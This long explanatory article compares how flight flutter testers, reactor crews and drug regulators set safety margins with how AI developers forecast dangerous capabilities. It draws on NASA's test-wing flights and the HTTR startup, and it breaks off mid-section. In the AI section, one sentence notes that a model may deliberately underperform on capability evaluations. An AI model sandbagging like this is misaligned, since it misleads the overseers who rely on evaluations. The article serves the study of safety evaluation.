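# Predicting failure before the next step: flight, reactor and drug testing compared with AI

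## What a safety margin is and what a model must predict to set one

A safety margin is the deliberate gap between the condition in which people run something and the condition at which they predict it will fail. Flight testers leave this gap in airspeed, reactor operators in reactivity (a measure of how near a core is to sustaining a chain reaction), and doctors in the dose when they first give a new drug to human volunteers. None of them can look up the failure point of a machine or drug that nobody has used before, so they approach it in steps and estimate before each step how much closer it will bring them.

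AI companies also move in steps, from one model to a more capable one. Several have published policies naming abilities they would regard as dangerous, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon. The companies would like to know before the next step whether the new model will have any of these abilities. Their forecasts can be compared with those in flight, reactor and drug testing, where people have made predictions, taken the next step and found out how wrong they were.

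### How a staged test works

Flutter is a self-feeding vibration that begins when airflow cancels the damping of an aircraft's structure. *Flight Testing with the Flutterometer* (Lind, 2003) describes how test teams look for the speed at which it starts. In the NASA programme it reports, a pilot flew to a chosen speed and altitude and held the aircraft straight and level for 30 seconds while instruments recorded the turbulence. The team then shook the test structure with a built-in device and measured the response. Engineers in a control room analysed the measurements and decided whether the pilot could go faster. If so, the team repeated the test at the next point.

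In *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer*, Hashii and Thompson write that control room engineers watching a risky flight either make sure the aircraft stays within limits set beforehand or work out in real time how it will behave at the next test point. Only the second requires a prediction. They also suggest that teams plan "stop and consider" points for discussion, for example after testing a structure to 80% of its design load and before going to 100%.

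Reactor crews build hold points into the whole startup. These are planned stops at which measurements must match predictions before the next step. *Startup Physics Testing of Advanced Reactors* (Bays, 2024) describes the usual order. Crews begin with checks that involve no nuclear reaction, such as whether the control rods drop fast enough and whether coolant leaks. Next they load fuel and bring the core to criticality, the state in which the chain reaction sustains itself. They then test at low power, below roughly 30%, before climbing towards full power. Bays sums up the fuel-loading stage as "We will go critical where we say we will." If the core goes critical at a different point than predicted, this is not necessarily dangerous, but the crew has learned at almost no power that its model of the core is wrong.

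### Margins from a model and margins from habit

*Safety margins of operating reactors* (2003), a report from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines the margin as the difference or ratio, in physical units, between the value of some quantity at which a component fails and its actual value in the plant. The report adds that engineers often know neither value precisely. In practice, they compare a calculated value with a limit the regulator has set, such as 1,200 °C for the metal cladding around the fuel. A calculated temperature of exactly 1,200 °C leaves no margin to the limit, but the fuel may still be some way from the failure that matters, which is losing a shape that coolant can cool. According to an OECD document on reactor safety, regulators set the limit conservatively enough to make the probability of failure negligible.

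The arithmetic behind a margin of this kind is short. Write *x* for the present condition, *s* for the size of the next step, *f* for the predicted point of failure and *e* for the largest error to expect in that prediction. The step is acceptable if

*x* + *s* + *e* < *f*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft is flying at 300 knots, the next step is 20 knots, the model predicts failure at 400 knots, and past tests suggest that the prediction can be off by 30 knots. The left side comes to 350 knots, so the pilot may proceed with 50 knots to spare. A failure model is a calculation that supplies both *f*, the condition at which a named failure begins, and *e*, the error in that prediction. Without *e*, nobody can tell whether the 80 knots between the next speed and the predicted failure is enough.

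Many respected margins are not calculated this way. Aircraft structures in the United States must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load that designers expect in service. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces the history of this factor, which has no single origin. In the early 1920s it was nominally 2.0. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a general design requirement in 1934, partly because engineers had noticed that existing aircraft with about that much spare strength flew safely. Another NASA paper, *Structural Deterministic Safety Factors Selection Criteria and Verification*, calls the way engineers choose such factors "conservative and arbitrary".

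The FDA, the American drug regulator, recommends that companies set the starting dose for a drug's first trial in healthy people by taking the highest dose that caused no significant harm in animals, converting it to a human equivalent, and dividing by a safety factor that is normally 10. For example, if that dose in rats is 62 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the standard conversion divides it by 6.2 to allow for body surface area, which gives a human equivalent of 10 milligrams per kilogram. Dividing by the safety factor then gives a starting dose of 1 milligram per kilogram. Some data support the conversion, but the agency calls the safety factor of 10 "a historically accepted value".

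A margin like this can be good. Decades of aircraft that held together are evidence for it, and a designer would be unwise to ignore them in favour of an untested calculation. But the evidence covers only aircraft much like the earlier ones, and only certain problems. Zipay and his colleagues list these as loads above the expected maximum, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thin but within tolerance. They insist that the factor does not cover mistakes in the structural analysis, so engineers still have to get the analysis right before they apply the 1.5.

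The two approaches also treat error differently. A conservative error places the failure nearer than it is, so the test stops early. Reactor analysts sometimes build in this error on purpose. The IAEA report describes "conservative" computer codes that contain deliberate pessimism and do not treat uncertainty separately. Analysts can instead calculate the most realistic value and add an explicit analysis of how far off it could be, but the agency accepts this only from codes that analysts have checked against experiments, experience at other plants or benchmark calculations. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate conservatism in safety cases* warns that too much conservatism produces bloated and expensive safety cases that the people responsible for a plant do not find credible.

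### Predicting beyond the tested range

A team that has measured an aircraft at 250 and 300 knots can predict its behaviour at 275 with some confidence, because it has data on both sides. But a failure that hasn't happened yet lies beyond the fastest speed anyone has flown, so every prediction of it is an extrapolation. Testing at speeds closer to the failure shortens the extrapolation but doesn't remove it.

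Testers can extrapolate by fitting a curve to their measurements and extending it, or by deriving the failure from a known mechanism. Flight testers have long used curves, measuring damping (how quickly a vibration dies away) at each speed and extending the trend to zero. Lind grants that damping reaches zero at flutter, but it may not fall in a straight line, and a curve that looks gentle at low speed may drop steeply later. His own tool, the flutterometer, starts instead from equations for the structure and the air flowing over it. It uses flight measurements to estimate how wrong those equations might be, then computes the lowest speed at which flutter could occur given errors of that size.

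The mechanistic model is not always the better guide. A Tech Briefs article on the same methods expects predictions from data alone to be highly accurate close to flutter, where little of the curve remains to be predicted, while the flutterometer is meant to stay cautious throughout. The article recommends starting with the flutterometer at low speed and relying more on the data as the aircraft nears the speed that the tool predicts. The mechanism is therefore useful mainly far from flutter, when the measurements so far give little indication of how the curve will end. Most real models combine mechanism and data. The flutterometer's equations, for example, needed values that engineers got by shaking the wing on the ground.

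### Five questions to ask of any prediction of failure

Five questions determine whether a prediction can support a safety margin, and they apply to AI models as much as to aircraft wings.

1. Is the failure named and defined? Flutter has a definition that instruments can check. A warning that "something bad" will happen above a certain speed does not, and no test could show it to be wrong.

2. Is there a distance variable? This is the quantity in which testers measure closeness to failure: airspeed, reactivity, drug concentration. It has to be something they can read at every step, and the failure has to sit at a particular value of it, at least within some known error. A number that merely tends to rise as things get more dangerous will not do.

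3. Is there a precursor signal? This means something measurable while still safe that changes in a known way as failure approaches, as damping does before flutter. The FDA advises companies to consider a safety factor above 10 when an animal study shows serious toxicity with no warning signs, since doctors might then not notice that they were nearing a toxic dose. Signals can also mislead. At the Fort St. Vrain reactor, Bays reports, neutron detectors outside the core mostly picked up neutrons from the outer fuel columns. Moving the control rods suppressed power there more than in the core as a whole, so the readings stopped tracking the reactor's average power.

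4. Has anyone checked the prediction against real failures? Its error is otherwise a guess. A long run of safe steps shows that the failure lay somewhere further on, without showing how much further. NASA got round this by building a small wing and flying it until flutter began, so that, as Lind notes in a companion paper, the true flutter speed was available to score the predictions against.

5. Can the test be stopped in time? The testers need to see the signal, decide and act before the failure arrives, and the step they have just taken must be one they can undo. The FDA counts irreversible harm in animals as another reason for a larger factor. Reactor crews try out safety equipment while the power is still so low that the reactor's safety does not yet depend on it.

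A poor answer to one of these questions need not rule out testing, but it is usually a reason to take smaller steps or widen the margin. Several of the FDA's grounds for raising its safety factor amount to poor answers to the third and fifth. It is harder to say how much wider the margin should be, and the FDA calls the size of the adjustment "largely a matter of judgment".

### What AI developers train and test

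The first stage of building a large language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor. He regards the later techniques as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining creates. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. It is calculated as the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

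Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training, or pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and training rewards it for succeeding, which makes the successful behaviour more likely. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on the international scientific report of that name, improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training. This complicates forecasts based on pretraining loss alone, because two models with the same loss may have different abilities after post-training.

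Developers use capability evaluations to test what a finished model can do, using tools, prompting and effort to draw out its abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes several designs. Some compare a new model's scores with those of an older one that the developer judged safe. Others test a single skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think novices lack and would need to make a weapon. The most realistic simulate much of an attack, for instance by asking novices to carry out a harmless substitute for the real steps, with half the novices using the model and half working without it.

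Developers call a capability dangerous if it would let a model cause or substantially assist severe harm. The Forum's report concentrates on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, on sophisticated cyberattacks, and on AI research that a model carries out by itself. A wing that flutters has stopped doing its job, but a model becomes dangerous in this sense by gaining abilities, often the same ones that make it useful to a chemist or a programmer. The point at which such an ability appears corresponds to the onset of flutter. Whether harm follows also depends on safeguards and on who is using the model.

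Evaluations resemble the measurements at a test point, but a low score can be hard to interpret. The model may lack the ability, may have refused the question, or may have deliberately underperformed. The Forum also warns that a model that fails with today's tools may pass with tools released later. Even a perfect evaluation would describe only the model tested. Predicting which later model will cross the line requires connecting the scores to a point of onset, and the Forum concedes that developers cannot yet reliably predict how gains on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world abilities. Where direct evidence is thin, it suggests expert judgement with "safety margins applied to account for uncertainty", which is closer to the FDA's safety factor of 10 than to a speed computed from a model of a wing.

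Forecasters can extrapolate from many trends. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to use it in shared safety standards. But trends can change, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note from the AI evaluator METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Forecasters also extrapolate from success on tasks, the length of task that a model can finish, and how often it misbehaves in small tests. Can they use any of these trends to predict, before the next model exists, where a named dangerous capability will begin, and to estimate how far off that prediction is likely to be?

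## Flutter: a test wing flown until it broke, 2001

Flutter is a good first case because engineers can write down the equation behind it, and because they could compare five prediction methods against the real failure of NASA's small test wing.

### How a wing begins to flutter

A wing can bend, so that its tip moves up and down, and it can twist, so that its front edge rises or falls relative to the back. Write *h* for the bending, *θ* for the twist and *x* for the pair (*h*, *θ*). For small vibrations, a simple form of the equation of motion is

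*Mx″* + (*D* + *ρVB*)*x′* + (*K* + *ρV*²*A*)*x* = 0.

*x′* and *x″* are the velocity and acceleration of the motion, *ρ* is the air density and *V* is the airspeed. *M*, *D* and *K* are two-by-two matrices that hold the wing's own mass, damping and stiffness. *B* and *A* hold what the air adds to the damping and the stiffness. Models used in practice are much larger and include the short delay before the airflow adjusts to a moving wing.

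The air's contribution to damping grows in proportion to *V*. When a wing moves upwards, the air meets it at a slightly lower angle and lifts it less, which resists the motion. At low speed the air therefore usually helps vibrations die away. Its contribution to stiffness grows with *V*². A nose-up twist increases the lift, which bends the wing upwards, but a wing held bent without any twist would feel almost no extra lift. The air therefore couples twist to bending much more strongly than bending to twist. This imbalance, which ordinary springs cannot produce, allows the airflow to add energy to the vibration over a complete cycle.

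The wing vibrates in distinct patterns, or modes, each with its own frequency. In each mode the motion is proportional to e^(*λt*), with *λ* = *β* + i*ω*, where *ω* sets the frequency and *β* sets how fast the vibration grows or dies away. Engineers usually quote the damping ratio *ζ*, which is close to −*β*/*ω* when damping is light. Each cycle multiplies the size of the vibration by e^(−2π*ζ*). If *ζ* is 0.05, the vibration shrinks by 27% every cycle. If *ζ* is −0.01, it grows by 6% every cycle, and at 16 cycles a second it nearly triples in a second.

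Engineers take zero damping as the failure point because vibration from a gust fades just below the airspeed where damping reaches zero, while just above it even the smallest disturbance grows until the structure breaks or some other effect limits the motion. In the classical case, rising airspeed brings the frequencies of a bending mode and a twisting mode together. The two motions begin to reinforce each other, and one mode gains damping while the other loses it.

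The distance variable is airspeed. Thinner air exerts less force at the same speed, so engineers convert airspeed to equivalent airspeed, the speed at sea level that would produce the same dynamic pressure, ½*ρ*V². They also record the Mach number, the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound, because air forces behave differently as an aircraft approaches Mach 1.

### The margin that regulators require

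Before a new aircraft flies, engineers shake it on the ground and measure the frequency and shape of each vibration mode. They use the results of this ground vibration test to correct a computer model of the structure, then add calculated air forces and solve for each mode's damping at a series of airspeeds. The predicted flutter speed is the lowest airspeed at which any mode's damping reaches zero.

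In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aeroelastic stability requirements* set the flutter margin for transport aircraft. The design must be free of flutter up to an equivalent airspeed 15% above the design dive speed, which is the highest speed engineers design the aircraft for. An aircraft with a dive speed of 400 knots must therefore be free of flutter up to 460 knots, where dynamic pressure is 32% higher because it grows with the square of speed. The rule also forbids any large and rapid loss of stability as the aircraft nears its dive speed, so a damping curve that stays level and then drops sharply near that speed is unacceptable even if it reaches zero only beyond the 15% margin.

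The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, describes a common way to show compliance. Engineers leave the structure's own damping out of the calculation and assume it is 0.03 in the units of their plots, equal to a damping ratio of 0.015. Below the dive speed, the air alone must not destabilise any important mode. Between the dive speed and 115% of it, the air may destabilise a mode, but only by less than the structure's own damping can absorb.

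This margin has changed over time. The American rule of 1931 required only that no surface show "any signs of flutter or appreciable vibration" in flight. In the mid-1940s, regulators drew on Army Air Corps research to impose a factor of 1.2 on airspeed, and a later amendment revised the margins. The FAA guidance does not show where the present 15% comes from. Under it, engineers vary the stiffness, mass and air forces in their model to see how far the flutter speed moves, but the minimum margin is the same whether the model is well tested or poor. So in the inequality *x* + *s* + *e* < *f*, *f* is calculated for the particular aircraft, while *e* is largely a convention. According to NASA Tech Briefs (2016), flight test teams used the same figure: they traditionally set the edge of the permitted range where damping trends suggested that flutter might be near, with 15% left for error.

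### The wing and its last flight

NASA's Aerostructures Test Wing was 18 inches (46 centimetres) long and weighed 2.66 pounds (1.2 kilograms). It had a foam core, a fibreglass skin and a hollow carbon-fibre boom, and it flew attached beneath an F-15 fighter. The engineers chose light, breakable materials so that any pieces striking the F-15 would do no damage, according to NASA Tech Briefs (2003). Six patches of piezoelectric material, which changes shape under a voltage, shook the wing, while 18 strain gauges and three accelerometers measured its response.

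In the ground vibration test, the first bending mode was at 14.05 cycles a second and the first twisting mode at 22.38. The team's original computer model could not match both the frequencies and the shapes of the modes, and minor changes in mass produced enormous changes in its predicted flutter speed. The engineers stopped using it to predict flutter and, as Lind describes, built a hybrid model that combined calculated masses with measured frequencies and mode shapes. At Mach 0.60, the hybrid predicted flutter at 445 knots equivalent airspeed.

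The flights took place in March and April 2001. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, reports 21 test points between Mach 0.50 and 0.83, at altitudes from 10,000 to 20,000 feet. At each point, the patches swept through frequencies from 5 to 35 cycles per second over one minute. Noise often hid the response of the bending mode, which was the one that eventually fluttered, and the engineers obtained usable damping values at only 15 of the 21 points.

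After completing the last test point, at Mach 0.825 and 10,000 feet, the pilot accelerated slowly towards the next one. Within five seconds, as the speed rose to Mach 0.830, the wing went from a stable vibration of about 3 *g* to an unstable one and broke at about 460 knots equivalent airspeed. The boom and roughly 30% of the wing came off and fell without hitting the F-15.

*A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) calls the acceleration between test points the most critical part of this kind of flight. Engineers compute damping at the test points, but between those points they watch the raw sensor traces and rely on experience. The NASA wing broke during one of these intervals. Five seconds is very little time to notice a growing vibration, tell the pilot and slow down. The team could accept the risk only because it had built an expendable wing.

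The measurements also differed from the textbook account. The bending mode lost damping while the twisting mode gained it, as theory predicts, but in wings of this type the twisting mode is usually the one that becomes unstable. The two frequencies did not visibly converge until the speed was very close to the flutter speed, so they would have given almost no warning.

### Five ways to predict the flutter speed

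The most common method is damping extrapolation, which extends the trend in damping to the point where it reaches zero. Reactor crews extrapolate neutron counts towards criticality in a similar way. Lind fitted a quadratic to the damping, which needs at least three good measurements.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team measures damping ratios of 0.050 at 300 knots and 0.048 at 350. A straight line through these points loses 0.002 every 50 knots, so it reaches zero 1,250 knots beyond the first point, at 1,550 knots. The aircraft then flies at 400 knots and the damping ratio comes out at 0.034. If *u* counts steps of 50 knots above 300, the quadratic through all three points is

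*ζ* = 0.050 + 0.004*u* − 0.006*u*²,

which reaches zero at *u* = 3.24, or about 462 knots. One more test point has lowered the prediction by more than 1,000 knots, and nothing in the first two readings suggested that this would happen. Small errors matter as well. With a reading of 0.050 at 350 knots, the first line would have been flat and would have given no flutter speed at all. With 0.036 instead of 0.034 at 400 knots, the quadratic would have put flutter at 474 knots.

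The envelope function avoids estimating damping directly. The envelope is the smooth outline of a wing's vibration as it fades after a sharp tap. Engineers calculate the average time within a fixed recording window, weighted by the height of the outline. This average is early if the vibration fades quickly. If the damping is zero, the outline stays level and the average is exactly halfway through the window. They fit a quadratic to the inverse of this average at different speeds and predict flutter at the speed where the curve reaches the value for a level outline. The NASA wing was not tapped, so Lind reconstructed its response to a tap from the frequency sweeps.

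The Zimmerman–Weissenburger flutter margin, which dates from 1964, combines the damping and frequency of two modes in one number. With *β*₁, *β*₂, *ω*₁ and *ω*₂ defined as above for each mode, the formula simplifies to

*F* = *β*₁*β*₂ [(*ω*₂² − *ω*₁²)² / (*β*₁ + *β*₂)² + 2(*ω*₁² + *ω*₂²) + (*β*₁ + *β*₂)²].

*F* is positive while both modes are stable and reaches zero as soon as either *β* does. It improves on damping alone because it includes the gap between the frequencies, which may begin to close while the damping is still level. In theory, *F* is a quadratic function of dynamic pressure for a wing with two interacting modes, under some further assumptions. The mechanism therefore determines the shape of the curve, and engineers need flight data only to fit its coefficients. This justification for using a quadratic fails if a third mode takes part.

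A fourth method uses ordinary turbulence instead of deliberate shaking. Engineers fit an autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) model, which describes each sensor reading as a weighted sum of earlier readings plus noise. The weights show whether disturbances die away, and engineers use them to calculate a margin that reaches zero at flutter. Lind found this method the hardest to apply. The theory assumes two modes, but the noisy data required a larger model, so he had to choose which parts of it represented the wing.

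The flutterometer is the only one of the five that uses a structural model of the wing. It compares the measured response at each frequency with the model's prediction, then widens the errors allowed in the model until the range of predictions includes the measurements. Lind reports that at one test point at Mach 0.60, this required allowing errors of 4% in stiffness, 2% in the air forces and 73% in structural damping, as well as large errors in the sensors. The flutter speed depends mostly on the stiffness and the air forces, so the damping error had less effect than its size suggests. With these errors allowed, the lowest possible flutter speed was 405 knots, 40 knots below the model's prediction without them.

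The flutterometer thus supplies both *f* and *e*, and did so after a single test point. At that stage, damping extrapolation could show that the wing was stable but could not predict anything.

### The predictions against the break

Lind first gave each method only the data from one Mach number at a time, as the underlying theory requires. The predictions are in feet per second of actual speed through the air. Actual speed at altitude is higher than equivalent airspeed, so the predictions cannot be compared directly with the 460 knots at which the wing broke. A dash means the fitted curve gave a negative or imaginary speed.

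| Mach number | Damping extrapolation | Envelope function | Zimmerman–Weissenburger | ARMA model | Flutterometer | "True" flutter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | 732 | — | 591 | 652 | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 | 696 | — | 715 | 697 | 705 |
| 0.65 | — | — | — | 2,867 | 741 | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 | — | — | 751 | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | — | 837 | 843 | 806 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 884 | 870 | 886 | 852 | 871 |

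At Mach 0.80, the five methods predicted flutter speeds between 852 and 886 feet per second, all within about 2% of the true value of 871. The Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin was off by only 1 foot per second. Damping extrapolation, the envelope function and the ARMA model all overestimated the flutter speed, which is the more dangerous error.

At lower Mach numbers, the methods that used flight data alone often failed. The worst result was the ARMA model's 2,867 feet per second at Mach 0.65, nearly four times the true value. That error would probably do little harm, because no test team would believe it. The envelope function's 732 feet per second at Mach 0.55 is more worrying because it looks reasonable but is 11% too high, which would use up most of a 15% margin. Lind attributes the failures to the data, since at low Mach numbers he had at most two good measurements for curves that needed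 three.

The "true" speeds in the last column also need some caution, because the wing fluttered only once, near Mach 0.8. Lind based the others on a model's characteristics and on assumptions about how the wing behaves. A flight could not have checked some of them. Dividing the true speed at Mach 0.70 by the Mach number gives a speed of sound of 1,130 feet per second, higher than in standard air at sea level, and the same holds for the rows above it. At those Mach numbers, the wing would have reached its flutter speed only in air denser than any at the surface. The flutterometer also relies on a model of the wing, so its steady error of about 1% at low Mach numbers is weaker evidence of its accuracy than the row for Mach 0.80, near where the wing fluttered.

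Lind then repeated the exercise using all the data collected up to each test point, regardless of Mach number, which is closer to what a control room would do. Mixing Mach numbers violates some of the methods' assumptions, but he considered this acceptable over the limited range of speeds. Below 350 knots, the methods that used flight data alone gave scattered predictions with no reliable trend. Above 350 knots, they all converged on 460 knots, and damping extrapolation and the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin did particularly well.

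The reason was the wing itself, whose damping showed no trend towards instability until about 350 knots. In his companion paper, Lind puts the first adverse sign at 375 knots or later. If an aircraft behaved this way and fluttered at 460 knots, a 15% margin would limit its dive speed to 400 knots. A flight test that stopped at 400 knots would have at most 50 knots, and perhaps only 25, in which to see the damping fall.

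The flutterometer's prediction dropped slightly after the first test point and then stayed constant, about 55 knots below the real flutter speed. Lind had set the tool so that the allowed errors could grow during the tests but never shrink, which he considered the safest choice, so good data at high speed could not improve the estimate. The control room used damping as its main guide and deliberately flew past the flutterometer's limit to find out how conservative it was. Stopping at that limit would have saved the wing but left the last 12% of the speed range untested.

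The hybrid model's flutter speed was already 15 knots too low before the flutterometer subtracted anything, and Lind concedes that this all but guaranteed a conservative result. The test therefore does not establish that a structural model makes predictions safe. If the model had overestimated the flutter speed by 50 knots, the same 40-knot allowance would have left the prediction 10 knots too high. The tool might have detected such a poor model and widened the allowance, but this flight could not test that. Lind suggested repeating the test with a more accurate model.

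A test of one wing also can't show which method is best. *Flutter Prediction from Flight Flutter Test Data* (Dimitriadis and Cooper, 2001) compared five methods on two simulated structures, which can reach flutter without damage. The best method on the simple structure estimates the coefficients of the equation of motion from flight data and then solves the equation. On the larger structure, damping fits and the envelope function were more reliable. The more a method assumes about the mechanism, the more its performance depends on whether those assumptions hold.

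### Tests that stop before flutter

The NASA wing is largely an exception, because ordinary flight tests rarely check their predictions of the flutter speed. Lind notes that earlier tests of the prediction methods had rarely come near that speed. American rules require flight flutter tests only up to the demonstrated dive speed. The 15% margin beyond that speed rests on analysis, sometimes supported by wind-tunnel models. A successful test therefore shows only that the flutter speed is higher than the speeds flown.

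Flight tests can miss flutter if they don't shake the aircraft hard enough. Kehoe describes a 1950s test in which sharp rudder movements produced no flutter at one speed, but small rockets then set it off at a speed 5 knots lower. The aircraft had already flown beyond its flutter speed without anyone noticing. In 1986, a Transavia PL12 completed its flutter tests without incident, but its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently on a later flight, when turbulence shook the aircraft harder than the tests had.

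Ordinary tests provide some checks, because engineers can compare measured damping and frequencies with the model's values at every speed they fly. A mismatch exposes an error in the model long before flutter. Sometimes the trend also gives a usable warning. During tests of a KC-135 fitted with winglets, two modes at 2.6 and 3.0 cycles a second began to interact, and their damping fell gradually until the team decided that going faster was unsafe. More rarely, pilots can safely fly to the point of zero damping, as they did in an F-16 with a particular load of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, because its oscillation grew only to a limited size. A straight line through the earlier measurements had predicted that point closely.

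But the F-16 was safe to check because its instability was mild, and the KC-135's damping gave a warning because it fell slowly, so the successes come disproportionately from gentle kinds of flutter. Kehoe doubted that the techniques of 1995 could give enough warning of a sudden loss of damping between test points, and an earlier crash gave him some reason for doubt. In 1935, the German engineer von Schlippe ran the first formal flutter tests by shaking aircraft at increasing speeds and watching for a larger response. His method worked on several aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed during a test. Investigators thought inadequate shaking and recording equipment was probably to blame.

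### Flying past flutter under active control

In 2018 and 2019, NASA found a way to reach flutter without losing the aircraft. The X-56A was a remotely piloted, tailless aircraft with very flexible wings 28 feet (8.5 metres) across. Sensors measured its motion, and a computer moved ten control surfaces along the back edge of the wings to counter any growing vibration. The flights were still risky, as Lockheed Martin had already lost the first of the two X-56As on its first takeoff with the flexible wings.

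*Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) reports 31 NASA flights that extended the speed range from 60 to 120 knots. The team's model had 325 variables and correctly predicted that the pitching of the whole aircraft would interact with the symmetric bending of its wings. The team increased speed by 10 knots at a time until it was within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed, then by 5. At each new speed, the pilot could continue the tests only if the damping ratio with the control system running exceeded 0.04. Flutter began at 111 knots with little fuel and at 114 knots with a full load.

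A control system that suppresses vibration also hides the aircraft's natural damping. The engineers therefore sent known signals to the control surfaces, used the response to work out how the aircraft would behave without the control system, and calculated the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin from that. The predicted flutter speed was far off at low speed but correct to within 1 knot when the aircraft was 10 knots from flutter.

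This agrees well with the result from the test wing, though it came 17 years later and from a very different aircraft. Again, the predictions became accurate only late in the test. At about 100 knots, some 90% of the way to flutter, the two motions began to interact and the damping of one of them began to fall. The 15% rule applies to transport aircraft, not to the X-56A, but if the team had left the same margin below 111 knots, it would have stopped at about 97 knots, before the damping began to fall.

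The team also confirmed the flutter speed directly. The computer moved the outer control surfaces quickly to shake the wings, then froze all the control surfaces so that the aircraft vibrated freely. It held them frozen for one cycle at first, and later for three or four, before the control system took over again and damped the vibration. Below 111 knots, the vibration faded by itself. About 2 knots above the onset of flutter, it nearly reached the test's limits by the third cycle, and the team tried no higher speeds with the controls frozen.

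Active control let the X-56A undo a step after flutter had begun, which the test wing could not do. But above 111 to 114 knots the aircraft depended on its control system, because flutter would return as soon as the system stopped. Schaefer and colleagues used the flight data to predict that a second kind of flutter, in which the wings bend and twist, would begin at 138 to 144 knots, depending on fuel. The fastest flight reached 120 knots, so this prediction has not been tested.

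## Reactor startup: the first criticality of Japan's HTTR, 1998

Flight testers try to stop before they reach flutter, but a reactor crew has to reach criticality, because a reactor produces no useful power without it. The danger is going critical unexpectedly or going too far past that point. Engineers therefore calculate how much fuel the core will need before loading begins, and the crew measures how close the core is to criticality after every addition of fuel.

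The High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR), a Japanese research reactor cooled by helium, first went critical on 10 November 1998. Its engineers had used two sets of computer codes to predict how much fuel this would take. Both gave the same answer with the same stated margin of error, and the actual amount was well outside that margin.

### How neutron counts show the distance to criticality

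When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some of these split further nuclei, while the rest escape from the core or are absorbed by other materials. The multiplication factor *k* is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Reactivity, *ρ* = (*k* − 1)/*k*, is zero at criticality (*k* = 1) and negative below it.

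No instrument reads *k* directly. Crews instead put a small neutron source in the core and count the neutrons that reach a detector. Suppose the source adds *S* neutrons in each generation. Those neutrons produce *kS* in the next generation, *k*²*S* in the one after, and so on. The total present at any time settles at

*S*(1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *S*/(1 − *k*).

The core multiplies the neutrons from the source by a factor of *M* = 1/(1 − *k*), an effect engineers call subcritical multiplication. At *k* = 0.9 the core holds ten times as many neutrons as the source alone would supply, and at *k* = 0.99 a hundred times as many. Each time the neutron count doubles, 1 − *k*, the remaining distance to criticality, has halved.

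*M* is hard to extrapolate because it grows without limit. Its inverse, 1/*M* = 1 − *k*, falls to zero at criticality, so the crew can plot it after each step and extend the line to the axis. Crews seldom know the exact strength of their source, so the Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), an American training handbook, uses the starting count rate divided by the current one instead. This rescales the curve but does not move the point where it reaches zero.

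Here is an example with invented numbers. A crew loads fuel in columns and uses its count at 9 columns as the reference, so the inverse count there is 1.0. The inverse count is 0.7 at 12 columns and 0.4 at 15. It falls by 0.1 per column, so the crew should expect it to reach zero, and the reactor to go critical, at 19 columns. If the detector gave 100 counts a second at 9 columns, it would give 250 at 15 and 1,000 at 18.

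The line is straight only if every step adds about the same amount to *k* and the detector counts a constant share of the neutrons. The handbook includes an exercise in which the crew withdraws a neutron-absorbing control rod instead of adding fuel. The last column below gives the results of extending a straight line through each reading and the one before it.

| Rod withdrawal (inches) | Counts per second | Inverse count | Predicted critical position (inches) |
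|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.00 | — |
| 2 | 55 | 0.91 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.75 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.58 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.42 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.26 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.10 | 13.2 |

The first prediction is almost 9 inches too high because the first two inches of withdrawal add little reactivity. From the third reading on, the predictions stay within a quarter of an inch of each other. At that stage the inverse count has fallen only a quarter of the way, whereas the flutter predictions for NASA's test wing converged only near the end.

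Early errors like this one are dangerous when the curve starts flat and steepens later, because a straight line through the flat part reaches zero too late. Crews prefer a curve that drops quickly and then levels off. A line through its early points reaches zero too soon, so they slow down before they need to. In slides from 2025, Bays labels this shape "Conservative Concave Up".

Reading the detector too early also produces an error on the unsafe side. After each change, the neutron population needs time to settle at its new level, typically one or two minutes according to the Department of Energy, and longer close to criticality. Until it settles, the count is too low, so 1/*M* comes out too high and criticality seems further away than it is. But the lengthening wait is itself a sign that criticality is near.

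### Why a critical reactor leaves time to react

In a typical reactor of this kind, a neutron might last about 0.0001 seconds before it is absorbed or escapes, which allows about 10,000 generations a second. At that rate, even a tiny excess over *k* = 1 would multiply the power very fast. Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons are released late. In uranium-235 fission, about 0.65% of neutrons come from fission products that decay seconds or minutes after the nucleus splits. Physicists call these delayed neutrons and the rest prompt neutrons.

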